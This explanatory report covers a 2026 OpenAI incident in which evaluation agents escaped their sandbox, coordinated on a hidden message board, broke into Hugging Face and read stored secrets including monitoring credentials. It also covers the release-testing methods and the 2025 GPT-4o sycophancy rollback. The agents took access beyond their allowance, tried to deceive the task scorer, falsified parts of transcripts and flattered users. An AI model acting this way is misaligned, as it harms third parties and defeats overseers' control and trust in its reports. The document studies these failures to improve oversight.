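| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses a break-in | An attacker had entered its systems | Who the attacker was | OpenAI, as a customer | Ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
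| 19 July: alert about unusual account activity | Something was wrong in OpenAI's research systems | Any link to Hugging Face | Security staff | Investigate, then stop the evaluations |

The messages began in training runs. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messaging and the internet access around that time. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whom the team told.

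On 27 June, the company's cybersecurity monitoring detected a port sweep, an attempt to find out which services are running on a network's computers. Responders completed the first two steps by confirming the sweep, tracing it to an ExploitGym run and identifying the message board. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI has not explained this advice. A port sweep might look normal in a test of hacking skills, but communication between agents that were supposed to be isolated was not part of the test. Agents had also gained administrator access to the package server the evening before and kept it until OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July.

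The agents' heavy activity made the package server unavailable late on 4 July. Responders noticed the compromise while restoring the server, when they found an unauthorised account and altered settings. They preserved the server's storage, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and brought a new server online early on 6 July.

On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand its importance. Without that information, rebuilding the server could seem sufficient. But OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an unreleased research model, while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

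The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the break-in for a week and that its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. On 20 July, OpenAI found credentials that its agents had collected. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

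Containment then took more than a week. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model and closely related models had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down another, little-used version. A complete register of models and runs would have made containment easier.

OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and wrote in the accompanying blog post that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the signals as ones that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

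Others have been harsher. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after the company had detected the behaviour. California has also sued OpenAI. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment. These are allegations about what the company knew as a whole, whereas the signals in the table reached different people and nobody had the complete list at the time.

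### What a behavioural dashboard could have shown

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%, in OpenAI's tests. After the incident, the company found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

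Some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, but the agents kept trying and increasingly used methods outside the rules. They were also more likely to use the message board when OpenAI set their reasoning effort higher. For some runs, the company set it far above the level available in its public products.

OpenAI could calculate the 93% only after it had found and read the messages. But it could have graphed requests to the package server without reading any messages. It could then have split the graph by reasoning effort and by whether a model had ever solved the task. Installing software shouldn't require many more requests just because a task is unsolved, so a large difference between the groups would have given the team a reason to read some transcripts.

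A similar graph for training would have needed to show severity as well as the overall rate. In one of the runs that produced the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. Attempts to probe systems outside the task also increased during training, and the model sometimes received a reward for them.

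OpenAI found the trends by using AI models to review past transcripts, when it already knew what to look for. A dashboard could have shown these trends in May, but it isn't clear that anyone would have chosen to graph them.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, in addition to the review of its monitoring system. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and a copy of the main message board, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

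The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90% of those who had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

The agents were mainly trying to deceive the software that scored the evaluation. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks properly, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject those answers. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not checking the transcripts this way, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

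OpenAI set the investigation's dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The investigation did not cover the events in May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, or how the company had investigated the incident. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of the advice on 27 June and the decision to resume on 7 July.

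In July, METR had published its own list of what outside investigators need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the list includes complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and search training data for similar behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had interviews and a large set of transcripts, many of which had small gaps. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident, and their investigation did not cover the model's training.

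Many transcripts also contained millions of tokens, and a person reading 6 tokens a second would need about 46 hours to read one million. Wijk and colleagues therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

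The transcripts recorded the approximate start and end of each session but not the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the sequence. The records were mostly reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, but only in small, obvious tests.

OpenAI describes the investigation as independent, but the arrangement leaves some doubt. The company chose the period, supplied the data, could remove non-public information from the published report, and provided about $400,000 of free access to its models for the analysis. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction.

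The reviewers took no payment, stand by their conclusions, and say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where noted. The company also gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. Wanting to stay on good terms with the company is more likely to have softened the report's tone than to have changed its count of messages. The narrow scope is a more serious limit, because the report did not examine the human decisions.

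### Why people let a run continue

Research on hospitals, aviation and spaceflight offers three possible explanations for why people fail to act on warnings.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after receiving too many. In a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, doctors and other primary care staff were less likely to accept software reminders about patients as they received more of them, particularly repeated ones.

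OpenAI's account contains little evidence of alert fatigue. On 27 June, the responders investigated the alert and traced its source, while fatigued staff would have been more likely to dismiss it. They may still have judged its severity less carefully because they saw many alerts from cybersecurity tests, but OpenAI has not published how many they received.

People over-rely on automation when they stop checking a system because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants performed simulated flight tasks while an automated system watched for engine faults. They missed more of the system's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. The difference disappeared when watching for faults was their only task, which suggests that people check a reliable system less when they are busy with something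 else.

This fits only part of the record. OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for these evaluations, so the lack of alerts from them should not have reassured anyone. Staff may have trusted the sandbox too much at first, but by 27 June the responders knew that agents were getting around its limits.

The danger may grow as people depend more on AI to summarise what other AI systems have done. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee that agents often do too much, too quickly, for humans to supervise them in detail, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Wijk and colleagues missed errors in their own analysis, which shows that the danger can affect even investigators who are looking for mistakes.

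People can also come to accept an anomaly gradually. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's rocket boosters after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage easier to treat as an acceptable risk.

A similar sequence occurred at OpenAI. Staff saw unauthorised messages in May and again in June, and testing continued both times. After the compromise in July, they fixed the server and resumed testing within two days. Familiarity also affected how OpenAI handled another incident. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous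 decade. OpenAI officials had known about the episode. The company said it had not disclosed it partly because it resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

David Robinson, who led work on the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's releases, described the company similarly when he resigned. According to MK.ru's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), he said it rushed from one launch to the next, with boundless optimism about solving problems as they arose. He wanted AI companies to plan more slowly and have multiple backups, as nuclear plants and busy airports do. His essay is evidence about the company's culture, but it does not show what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June.

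Another, simpler explanation is that the information did not reach the right people. In Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, the same engineers and managers reviewed the damage repeatedly. At OpenAI, the signals in May, June and July reached different groups, and the leaders who handled the July compromise did not know what the others had seen. Vaughan also described how an organisation's divisions and reporting lines can hide information even when nobody intends to conceal it, which she called structural secrecy. On the published evidence, poor communication explains the decision to resume better than gradual acceptance does. The advice on 27 June is harder to explain this way, because the on-call staff knew about the message board.

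### OpenAI's new rules

In its August report, OpenAI set out new rules for responding to signs of misbehaviour. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour who can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

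The new rule reverses the default by requiring staff to stop an evaluation after an alert unless they can prove that the alert is wrong. On 27 June, staff continued the evaluation because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it, because they had already established that the alert was right.

If the team had followed the rule after the 19 July alert, taking the full 30 minutes each for notification and assessment, it would have paused the runs by 13:03 UTC. That is more than four and a half hours earlier than it did, and before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. But the alert came from a cybersecurity tool, not a model-based monitor, and responders did not immediately know which evaluation had caused it, so they might not have found the runs in time to meet the deadline.

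The rule's effect also depends largely on what counts as a false alert. If a responder can clear an alert because the behaviour is common in cybersecurity tests, the rule would not have changed the outcome on 27 June. Responders can't read a million-token transcript in half an hour, so they will need AI summaries, which can be wrong. If false alerts often lead to pauses, researchers may press staff to clear alerts quickly. OpenAI could check for this by reviewing a sample of cleared alerts and recording how many should not have been cleared.

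OpenAI is also developing a tool to find and stop evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. It plans to have the system end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time.

The company also plans to specify who can pause or end activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Set severity levels will determine when staff must escalate a case, and unauthorised coordination between agents may be one trigger. That trigger could have brought the message board to senior staff's attention in May, even though the board had not yet caused any known damage. The August report gives no names or job titles for the people who will make these decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the person who approves a restart will be independent of the team that wants it.

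A separate set of rules covers disclosure to the public. OpenAI announced them on 16 September in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams, who then assign it to one of three tracks:

- Cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
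- Cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12 business days.
- Complex cases, which have no fixed deadline.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a flagged case needs further investigation. The team that noticed the messages in late May would therefore have had a clear place to report them. But the framework's deadlines apply to publication, so it doesn't replace the rules for pausing a run. A break-in at another company would probably count as a complex case and have no deadline.

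OpenAI published six reports with the framework. One described agents that used a software repository as a message board, and another, agents that shared files through a public website although their task allowed only local files. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI admitted its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and too infrequent. The company had often waited until it could combine several cases or include them in the documents for a new model.

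The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases to publish. In ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called it a step in the right direction but pointed out that the process remains internal. California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how much the company's choice of what to publish could matter. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public.

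## Comparing a new version with the old one and releasing it in stages

In a public release, unlike a test run, the team has a working version to compare with the new one and to return to if the new one fails. Teams usually compare the two in stages. The early stages put no users at risk but only approximate real use, while the later stages test the new version on real requests, where any fault affects users.

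| Stage | What it can catch | Who is exposed to a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluations on both versions | Lower skill and known kinds of bad behaviour | Nobody |
| Copied traffic | Faults in realistic conversations, including some that nobody wrote a test for | Nobody, although the team has to process users' conversations |
| Internal use | Odd tone, broken features and problems that emerge over days of work | Staff and the company's own systems |
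| A/B test | Differences in what users prefer and do | A small group of users, often for weeks |
| Canary release | Crashes, delays and other common faults | Often 1% to 10% of traffic |
| Wider release | Rare faults, faults under full load and slow harms | Eventually everyone |
| Rollback | Nothing new, but it limits the damage | Everyone gets the old version's faults back |

### Comparisons that users never see

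A team first runs both versions on the same fixed evaluations and compares the results by category as well as overall. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports evidence, from several model versions, that tests aimed at specific risks can find declines that do not show up in overall scores. A change can also help one task and harm another. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), additions to a prompt had different effects on how well a model kept to a strict data format, used its sources and followed instructions.

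Fixed evaluations cover only the problems somebody thought to test, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether sessions came from evaluations or real use. It classified 99% to 100% of sessions from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

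Copied traffic is harder to recognise. In shadow mode, the service sends copies of live requests to the new version and stores its answers, but users see only the old version's answers. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (2025) describes this step in the release of software that screens for attacks. There, shadow mode follows offline tests and a review of differences between versions, and the whole process takes days to weeks.

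OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar test using past conversations. Software removes identifying information, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then counts the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour.

Williams and colleagues used this method to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and also tried it on earlier GPT-5 models whose real rates were already known. Across several releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. But on the statistical test the researchers had planned for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than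 assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, and they expect to be able to reduce those differences.

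The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It also simulates only one reply, so it doesn't show how a conversation would develop if the user reacted to the new version's answers. Shadow mode has the same limitation, because the user's next message responds to the old version. When the model uses tools, a copied request must not send a second email or change a real file, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' results.

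Next, staff use the new version in their own work. They may notice an odd tone or a broken feature that no test covered, but they are not typical users and may be using a version that differs from the public one. For example, an experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the Claude Code caching bug of 2026 harder to notice.

### A/B tests and guardrails

In an A/B test, software assigns users at random to the old or the new version, and the team compares the two groups over the same period. Random assignment prevents a changing mix of users from distorting the comparison. Each user should stay on one version, because the team can't measure the effects of long use in people who keep switching.

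Before the comparison, the team should decide which metric it hopes to improve (the goal metric) and which metrics must not get worse (the guardrail metrics). The goal metric might be the share of programming tasks that users complete. Guardrail metrics might include waiting times and the rates of errors and harmful replies.

The team needs evidence that the new version improves the goal measure. For a guardrail, it needs evidence that any decline is smaller than a margin it has agreed to tolerate, and a test that finds no significant decline does not show this. Suppose each version produces 100,000 replies, and the new one gets 14 negative ratings per 1,000 while the old one gets 13. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, a range of true values consistent with the data, runs from about 0 to 2 per 1,000. A conventional test would narrowly fail to find a significant difference. But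 if the team's margin is 1.5 per 1,000, the new version has not passed, because the true increase could be about 2.

Adding guardrails makes it harder for a good version to pass. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it will pass all ten only 35% of the time. The team therefore needs to choose a few important guardrails and collect enough data for each.

### Repeated checking

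Teams like to watch the results of an A/B test as they arrive and stop when the difference looks convincing. This produces many false alarms, because two equally good versions can differ by chance, and each additional look is another opportunity to mistake that for a real difference.

The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* reports false-alarm rates that Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 for repeated tests on accumulating results. With five evenly spaced tests, each at the 5% level, the rate is 14.2%. It rises to 37.4% with 100 tests and 53% with 1,000. Five tests on separate data would give a higher rate, about 23%, than five on accumulating data, where each test includes the earlier data and the results therefore tend to agree.

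Sequential tests let a team check results repeatedly without raising the false-alarm rate, by requiring stronger evidence at each look. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a simple version from medical trials. Testing at the 5% level at each of ten looks raises the false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, but a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. McPherson advised researchers to specify the number and timing of looks in advance.

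Other methods let a team check the results as often as it likes. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) defines p-values that remain valid whenever the team decides to stop. A p-value is the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if nothing had changed. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes how Adobe built a related method into its testing service. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) ran simulations with no real effect and checked the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

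Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, developed a method at Meta for experiments with a fixed deadline. Each day, it calculates the probability that the new version would pass the final test, given the results so far. The experiment stops early if that probability is very high or very low. Across about 2,000 experiments, this reduced the average length from 14 days to 8, with a false-alarm limit of 10%.

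The calculation has to allow for the same users returning each day, because their behaviour on Tuesday resembles their behaviour on Monday. Perini and colleagues calculate how many independent days *t* days of data are worth:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *t*² / (sum of the correlations between all pairs of days, counting each day with itself)

If every pair of days had a correlation of 0.2, the correlations over 14 days would sum to 14 + 14 × 13 × 0.2 = 50.4, and the data would carry as much information as about four independent days (196/50.4).

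A sequential test also works only if teams follow its stopping rule. Teams at Meta often waited after a signal to stop, sometimes to let guardrail metrics settle. If a team keeps collecting data after a signal that the new version has failed, the version may later appear to succeed by chance. Perini and colleagues recommend having software carry out the decision. They also warn that tests stopped early because of good results tend to exaggerate the improvement.

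Their method shortens testing on a single goal measure, but a launch also depends on guardrail measures. A team releasing a chatbot could stop immediately if it sees evidence of harm, but wait a minimum time before accepting evidence of success, so that problems have longer to appear.

### Setting up a canary release

A canary release is a partial, time-limited release that helps a team decide whether to continue the rollout. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its reliability workbook, explains how this limits damage. If a new version receives 5% of traffic and fails 20% of those requests, the overall error rate rises by 1 percentage point. A rise this small is hard to see in the total, so the team needs separate graphs for each version.

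Canaries and A/B tests both compare two groups, but a canary is usually meant to catch obvious damage. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a 1% canary can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes but not a subtle change in quality. Spotify treats the canary as the first stage of a phased release, so in some companies it comes before any A/B test. The navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. Waze's software is very different from a language model, though, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) notes that canary releases have received little formal study for models whose input data are changing.

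The team can base the canary's size and duration on the rarest fault it wants to see. A service with 10 million requests a day sends 100,000 of them to a 1% canary. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 requests, the chance that it doesn't appear that day is (1 − 0.00001)<sup>100,000</sup>, or 37%. For a 95% chance of at least one occurrence, the canary needs about 300,000 requests.

| Canary share | Requests per day | Days for a 95% chance of at least one 1-in-100,000 fault | Failures in the first hour if 20% of requests fail |
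|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 30 | 83 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 3 | 833 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 0.6 | 4,167 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 8,333 |

A small canary limits the damage from common faults but takes a long time to reveal rare ones, so many teams begin with a small share of traffic and increase it in steps. The table also applies only if someone recognises the fault whenever it occurs. If the monitors catch only half of the occurrences, the team needs twice as many requests.

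Even a large canary should run through the busiest part of the day, because performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, according to Google. For changes to prompts, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends sending 5% to 10% of traffic to the new version for 24 to 48 hours. Google also advises running one canary at a time and choosing perhaps no more than a dozen metrics. The team should compare the canary with the old version over the same hours, since a difference from last week's results could come from a change in traffic.

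The team should write down the stop conditions before the canary begins. Suppose 0.3% of requests normally fail. A 1% canary receives about 4,167 requests an hour, so 12 or 13 failures an hour would be normal. If the team stops the canary at 25 failures in an hour, it will stop about 3% of day-long canaries by chance, assuming failures are independent. If the new version doubles the error rate, the canary has a 78% chance of being stopped within two hours.

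Other signals need different conditions. One confirmed case of an agent accessing a system without permission could be enough to stop the canary. The canary should also pause if a graph is missing, because the team can no longer see whether the other conditions hold.

A canary can pass despite having a fault if the control has the same fault. *Canary Analysis* (2018), which describes Google's automated system, explains that the system checks whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms.

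### Slow harms, wider release and rollback

Some effects, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, develop only over weeks of use. A larger canary doesn't help detect them, because a million people who each use the new version for two days provide no evidence about what happens after a month.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, but people who were already lonely or distressed may also have used ChatGPT more. The result is still a reason to check who is using a product more, and why, before treating increased use as a success.

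A team can study slow effects by widening the release but leaving a random group on the old version for several months. The group has to be large. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting an increase to 0.10% would take about 148,000 users per version, by the sample-size formula given earlier. If the new version turns out to be safer, the group left on the old version will also have faced more risk during those months.

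Each time the team widens the release, it should check the stop conditions again and keep the old version ready to run. A rollback ends users' exposure to the new version but can't undo the effects of advice they have already followed. It also restores any faults in the old version, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The case is useful for studying release decisions because OpenAI had evaluations, expert testers and an A/B test, and still launched the update.

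During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each reply the model writes. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

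Adding a new signal can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest reply. If user ratings make up 40% of the total, the honest reply scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, so training favours the flattering reply.

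According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and chose the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The offline evaluations, which OpenAI ran before users tried the model, also generally looked good.

The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating. If those ratings favoured flattery, the A/B test would favour it too. Counting flattering replies directly would have been a more independent check, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Its written principles already prohibited sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

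Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had created a channel to discuss its sycophancy before the launch.

OpenAI weighed these objections against the favourable figures and launched the model because users in the test had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered the biggest mistake to be trusting evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

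A vague objection is hard to weigh against numbers, and a company that stopped for every one would seldom release anything. But the team could have tested this one by giving both versions the same bad business plans and counting how often each praised them. If the old version had praised 20% of the plans and the new one 40%, about 80 plans per version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

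OpenAI rolled out the update from Thursday to Friday, then spent two days watching early use and feedback. By then the update had reached everyone on ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, so the monitoring could no longer limit exposure the way a slow release would have.

Users quickly posted examples. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more serious report, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth.

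Late on Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to GG, a version from late March. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates, including GG, as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going further back would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

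In its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use changes over time. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good;
- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests;
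- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some versions earlier, in an "alpha" phase;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) included a sycophancy evaluation in which lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

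OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model can learn to avoid what the scorer detects without becoming more honest in other ways, so the offline improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises a similar worry, that training against obvious flattery may leave subtler forms that people don't notice. The fall in sycophancy in real traffic is more convincing, though it also depends on what the scorer counts as sycophantic.

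The company later extended this work to users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says an update on 3 October, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-5.1 gave slightly worse replies about mental health in offline tests but slightly better ones in early traffic, with low statistical confidence. The offline tests used conversations close to a worst case, so both results could be correct. In 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content in typical use, alongside its scores on difficult prompts.

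Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had improved its safeguards for such conversations.

These results concern the models' behaviour and are little evidence of how OpenAI now makes launch decisions. Georgetown Law noted in a July 2025 brief that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Georgetown Law also asked who had approved the April update and what score would have been too low for release.

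### User complaints as evidence

Users found the GPT-4o problem after OpenAI's checks had missed it, as they did with Anthropic's faults in 2025 and the Claude Code changes in 2026. Users try a model on far more tasks than any test suite contains and can describe problems nobody has thought to measure.

Complaints become useful mainly after a wide release, because few people report any given fault. Suppose 0.1% of users complain in a normal week, and a new fault affects 1% of users, of whom one in 200 reports it. In a test with 100,000 users, the fault adds 5 complaints to the usual 100, a number that typically varies by about 10 by chance. After a release to 100 million users, it adds 5,000 to the usual 100,000, which typically varies by only about 316. Complaint numbers also rise and fall with news coverage and jokes on social media, so even a large increase needs checking.

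A team can learn more from complaints by recording which version each user had and comparing complaint rates between the two groups of an A/B test. It should also ask for the conversation, since "it got worse" could describe anything from a slow server to a change of tone. With enough examples, the team can write an evaluation and run it on both versions.

Users also tend to complain about problems they notice and dislike. They may be satisfied with flattery or with a false but convincing answer. Praise for a bad plan is pleasant immediately, but the plan's consequences come after the user has rated the reply. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict human preferences often chose convincing, sycophantic answers over more accurate ones.

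In March 2025, before the HH update, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. The emails were praise, but they were also an early sign of the problem. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it couldn't tell how many other satisfied users were in trouble.

After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A team that only counted complaints would have seen them as a reason to restore some of the flattery.

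## Deciding whether a system is ready to ship

Evaluations, A/B tests and canary releases produce evidence about a new version, and someone then has to decide whether that evidence is good enough. A readiness review is a formal check of the evidence against set requirements before release.

Google has long held such reviews for its online services. Its SRE book describes the production readiness review, which a service has to pass before a reliability team will take responsibility for running it. The reviewers look at the service's design, monitoring, emergency procedures, capacity and performance, and at how engineers change it. For product launches, Google also used a checklist and a team of launch engineers who signed off on launches they judged safe. Each question on the checklist needed a justification, ideally an earlier launch that had gone wrong.

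A sound review has five parts:

- **Requirements written before anyone knows the results.** If a team chooses the pass mark after seeing a score of 79%, a pass mark of 78% can easily start to look reasonable.
- **Evidence for each requirement**, including the number of trials and the conditions of the test. "No problems found" means little if the team ran only 50 trials.
- **A named decision-maker**, who accepts the remaining risk and gives reasons in writing.
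- **Someone who can block the release**, and whose career doesn't depend on the launch date.
- **Conditions for stopping later**, since a decision that was right on launch day can become wrong when use of the model changes.

OpenAI had no requirement about sycophancy when it launched the GPT-4o update in April 2025, so it had no agreed way to weigh its testers' doubts against the good A/B results.

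### What a frontier model adds

A frontier model can be fast and reliable but still help someone commit a serious crime or act outside its instructions, so its developer also needs other kinds of evidence to decide whether to ship it.

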